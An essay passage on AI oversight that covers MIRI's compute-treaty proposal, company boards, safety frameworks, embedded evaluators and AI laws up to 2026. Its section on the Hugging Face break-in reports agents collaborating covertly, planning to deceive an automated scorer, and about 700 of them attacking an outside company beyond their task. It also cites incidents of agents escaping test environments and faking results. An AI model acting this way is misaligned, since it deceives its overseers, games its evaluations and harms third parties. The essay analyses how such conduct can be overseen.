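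To enforce the limits, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the time that 16 of them would need to reach the prohibited size, even at full speed, is:

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

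An unmonitored group of chips could therefore break the rule only very slowly. Hardware has advanced so far since 2003 that a single chip can now reach 10¹⁵ operations per second, the limit that Hibbard's draft regulation of that year set for a whole machine.

The draft treaty would also restrict research, because better methods could make a fixed limit on computing useless. If new ideas halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. The treaty would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. This is its most intrusive part, because it is harder to tell what researchers are thinking about than to count chips. It is also the closest to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

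Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

### The premises that changed after 2001

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a ban on AI would fail and leave the field to people who cared less about safety. MIRI never refuted this argument. It said the difficulties of a treaty were obvious and explained that, until recently, it had put more hope in a technical solution.

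The difference is easiest to see in Yudkowsky's own example from 2001, in which relinquishment needed at least a 78% chance of success to be the safer choice. The example put the risk without it at only 20%. Now suppose that the risk without a ban is 90%, that a successful ban removes it and that a failed one raises it to 95%. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success, p, satisfies:

(1 − p) × 0.95 < 0.90, so p > 0.05

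The new figures are illustrative and do not come from the institute. On these assumptions, a treaty is worth trying even though it would probably fail, because nearly everything would be lost without one.

The leading projects have changed too. In 2001 Yudkowsky trusted that the most capable researchers would have the most advanced projects, and he hoped that his own nonprofit would be among them. In 2017 the institute still hoped that a small and unusually careful project would build a limited AI and use it to end the period of greatest danger. Large companies lead instead, using a method that the institute tried and failed to replace. Because these companies need huge numbers of chips from a few factories, a ban is easier to enforce than it seemed when Yudkowsky was worrying about a lone hacker, which supports Hibbard's position on enforcement.

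The institute still believes that nobody could restrain a hostile superintelligence and that one failure could be final, so it wants the treaty to cover the whole world. It also still wants superintelligence to exist one day, so it seeks a very long delay rather than permanent relinquishment. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one.

### Objections to the new position

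Some of the criticism came from the institute's staff. In a note to the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart agreed that the institute could help with policy in the short term but thought it was better suited to research. She wanted it to work on safety standards and make technical arguments to government advisers and the people who run AI laboratories. She expected this to achieve more within one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. A reader of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could succeed in politics.

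Another reader objected that it was too early to give up on a technical solution, estimating that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the central problem and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can look stuck until someone drops a mistaken idea, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that it was unnecessary. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from MIRI's failure that the problem is hopeless. It is less useful to a government, which cannot count on a breakthrough before the companies finish building AGI.

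Another worry was that if AI systems appeared to become safer over the next few years, the public might stop listening to people who had said this was almost impossible, even if the progress was not real. A defender of the institute replied that it had to say what it believed, and admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if a solution were likely to come in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the institute's premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and prefer to make institutions more resilient. They think that trying to keep AI out of most people's hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. The same formula gives a very different answer for somebody who shares their outlook. If the risk without a halt is 5%, and a failed attempt would raise it to 10%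 by provoking conflict or driving work into secret, the attempt lowers the risk only if it is more likely than not to succeed. A successful halt would also deprive people of whatever benefits the new AI systems would have brought.

Under the treaty, governments would also have to judge whether an AI design was safe before ending a halt. Yudkowsky had doubted in 2001 that officials could do this. Bourgon acknowledged the problem and passed on Soares's suggestion that researchers turn from AGI to enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into computers, where success would be easier to recognise. The enhanced people could then work on AI safety, though governments would still have to decide when to trust their answer.

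## Company boards, outside evaluators and laws, 2014 to 2026

MIRI's proposed treaty would need many governments to act together. Companies, nonprofits and individual governments have meanwhile set up weaker kinds of oversight, some similar to the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted. The strength of each depends on who appoints the overseer, what the overseer can inspect, whether it can stop work, and whether the public learns what it found.

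### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, the British AI company that Shane Legg had co-founded, in January 2014. According to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, the sale reportedly depended on Google creating an "ethics board" for the project, though the magazine did not know what that would involve. Three years later, when the Guardian published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, neither company had told the public who sat on the board.

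DeepMind's managers kept seeking more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. An ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

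Senior executives can stop a project, so this board may have had more power than a panel of outside professors. But its members had the same commercial interests as the rest of management, and nobody outside the company could find out whether they had ever objected.

An outside panel formed in 2016 to review DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service. Unlike the ethics board, it published annual reports, but it had no authority over the work. Google reportedly disbanded it in April 2019 (Engadget, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*). Earlier that month, Google had cancelled a new external advisory council after people objected to some of its members.

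### OpenAI's charter and nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its April 2018 charter, it accepted a primary duty to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It expected to work out the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI kept the power to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, so no outsider had the authority to decide when the promise applied.

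When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

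The board never said it had acted because an AI was dangerous, so the episode did not test whether directors could halt a dangerous AI. But it suggests that a legal right to stop a company has little effect if staff and investors can take the work elsewhere. A board that wanted to halt a valuable project would probably meet at least as much resistance.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own release standards. The committee has perhaps the clearest veto power of any body inside an AI company, but it is still part of OpenAI and does not have to publish its findings. Its power over releases is also of limited use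 against harm that happens before release, which is when OpenAI's most serious known accident occurred.

### The developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described such policies as conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). For example, a company might promise that if a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until the model has stronger protection against misuse and theft.

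These frameworks let outsiders compare what a company does with a stated rule instead of a vague intention. They also resemble the Singularity Institute's 2001 advice that a developer add each safeguard one step before it becomes necessary. But the company writes the rule and can change it, usually runs the tests, and decides whether the model has passed.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one get ahead. Yudkowsky had similarly allowed a project to launch early if waiting was more dangerous, in 2001. But competitors are usually close behind, so a pledge that exempts a company without a significant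 lead will rarely apply when it matters most.

A pause that covers several companies avoids this problem. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. In the weakest version, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In another, they agree with one another to pause. In a third, a single auditor tests all their models, and they all pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Only the legal version binds a developer that doesn't want to join, though with a shared auditor the company with the most to lose would at least not be judging its own model.

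### Government institutes and METR

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Companies do not choose or pay its staff, which makes it more independent than any company board. It tests models before release and publishes some of the results. But companies give it access by agreement, and it cannot block a release, so its effect depends on whether companies or the government act on its findings.

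METR's position was less formal at first. While still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it tested a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in 2023. ARC cautioned that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing and further training the final version itself. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described this early work with companies as "informal" pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and free computing.

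By 2025 METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. For a pilot review that year, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such reviews give readers an outsider's opinion of evidence that the company won't publish, but METR was mostly assessing an argument Anthropic had written rather than searching the company's records itself.

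Other outside testers had often worked on the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research hopes to do more of this work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but an accident in July 2026 supports it.

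### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, where nobody could exploit the weakness.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal server. Some noticed traces of the others there and turned part of the server into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

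Within hours the agents worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything. They did not use this trick, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI apparently had no such check. The agents nevertheless began large joint projects to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

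This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The paper is also unusually open about the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. A later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice to settle questions and fill gaps in the data, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

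OpenAI could remove non-public information from the evaluators' report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such passages. The evaluators wrote that, apart from the cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stood by their main findings. Any overseer that works by invitation has this problem, however honest its staff are, and a legal right to enter would reduce it.

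The amount of evidence was another difficulty. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. Access matters a great deal here, as a simple illustration shows. Suppose that one transcript in 500, at random, contains some important behaviour. The chance that a set of transcripts includes at least one example is:

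30 transcripts: 1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 0.06

1,300 transcripts: 1 − 0.998¹³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

If the AI readers miss half the examples, the chance of finding one among 1,300 falls to about 73%. A company that hands over a small selection could therefore hide a rare problem without meaning to.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it or checked its claims, and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wanted later investigations of the worst incidents to go further, with independent researchers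 leading or reviewing them and able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarised his plan. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check whether it was following its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

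Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman endorsed employee-like access and promised that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

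Anthropic's choice of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to reconcile with its own standards. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent and should not, for example, own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An evaluator that earns money from a client in two ways has more to lose by displeasing it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

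In October, before the outside evaluators arrived, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and it is hard to tell from outside who is right. Either way, such fear could weaken evaluations, because evaluators who don't know where to look rely on employees to tell them.

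OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. The terms for the other three varied a good deal (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

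| Assessor | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Selected models, training data and monitoring records. | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests. A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI approves the staff. | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
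| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models during training. | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public. |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI had not pre-approved contacted Apollo's team, the team would have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

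Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examined. Mowshowitz was more favourable. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and voluntarily commissioned valuable work, but that the programme clearly fell short of Altman's promise. His view seems fair. The assessors will see much more than testers of a finished model usually do, and Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers can at least discount the results accordingly.

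The companies also have a legitimate security reason for some of the restrictions. Evaluators with deep access to an unreleased model are another target for thieves, and METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Security could justify locked computers and staff screening, but it is a weaker reason for choosing which employees an assessor may talk to.

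METR has less trouble with money than many overseers, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that a whole system of evaluators would need a workable way to pay for itself. A few donors can support two or three nonprofits, but they could stop giving.

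No embedded evaluator has the power to stop anything. Transluce's agreement comes closest, because Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation. The committee could hold back a model if Transluce found a problem, but the decision would still be made by insiders.

### What the laws require

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is much less strict and relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training.

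Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and protect employees who report safety concerns. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

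New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, which would also have collected complaints about them. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but from the most lenient certifier, so the state would have had to supervise the certifiers closely.

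The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, the largest fine would be:

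0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

A $1 million penalty in California would be 0.005% of the same sales, although the state could seek it more than once.

The Commission is much closer than the American states to the agency that Hibbard wanted in 2003. It is independent of the companies, can examine their models, and can stop a model from being sold. Its main weakness is that these powers apply to the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one.

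### Rules that a court can check

These laws mostly require a company to explain what it is doing, keep to that explanation, report accidents and, in Illinois, let somebody check. Unlike Hibbard's 2003 draft regulation, they do not tell a developer how to build an AI.

Yudkowsky objected that no law can be both checkable in court and enough to guarantee safety. Legislators have in effect accepted part of this objection by choosing rules that a court can check and giving up on a guarantee. A judge can determine whether a report arrived within 15 days without a theory of what makes an AI safe. A company can also improve its methods without waiting for a new law, which addresses his fear that an official theory would get in the way of a better one.

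A careless company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly, and an audit of its compliance would then be of little use. SB 53 also allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the company could lawfully drop a pledge to pause.

Evaluators have been trying to make those promises more precise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. In its OpenAI pilot, for example, Apollo will test the claims that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls and that monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so. An auditor can test such claims much more easily than a general statement that a model is safe. The approach narrows the gap that Yudkowsky described but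 does not close it, because the claims may all be true and still not cover the next failure.

### Too weak or too heavy

The definition of a reportable accident is one reason to think the rules are too weak. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures somebody. The attack on Hugging Face, in which 700 agents broke into the company, did neither. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that part excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it and requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute both conditions. A law meant to give early warning should probably cover such an attack clearly.

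Amodei, whose company would have to obey stricter rules, has called for governments to have more power than most American laws give them. According to Outlook India, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should be able to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that present significant risks. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's support for stricter rules weakens the claim that no developer could work under them, but it does not prove that the rules are good, because a large company can gain from rules that burden smaller rivals.

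Other critics think the existing laws do harm. Amodei has defended SB 53 and the RAISE Act by arguing that the $500 million threshold spares small companies, but startups dispute this, Lawfare reported. They might, for example, have to meet conditions that a large developer passes on to its customers. Newsom made a different complaint about SB 1047 in 2024. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

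In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules.

The White House produced a voluntary accord instead of a national law. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The companies choose the evaluators and largely decide what the evaluators see. Critics quoted by CNBC compared this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted. Mowshowitz suspected that the accord had also given OpenAI an easier promise to keep than the one Altman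 made in September.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced those assessors. He alleged that the company had tested powerful models without adequate security or monitoring, and he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He accused OpenAI of public nuisance and unfair competition, legal concepts much older than any AI law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

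These are allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, a court will be able to compel changes that none of OpenAI's assessors could order, but only at one company and months or years after the accident. OpenAI's complaint is fair, but it is also a reason for rules that apply to every major laboratory.
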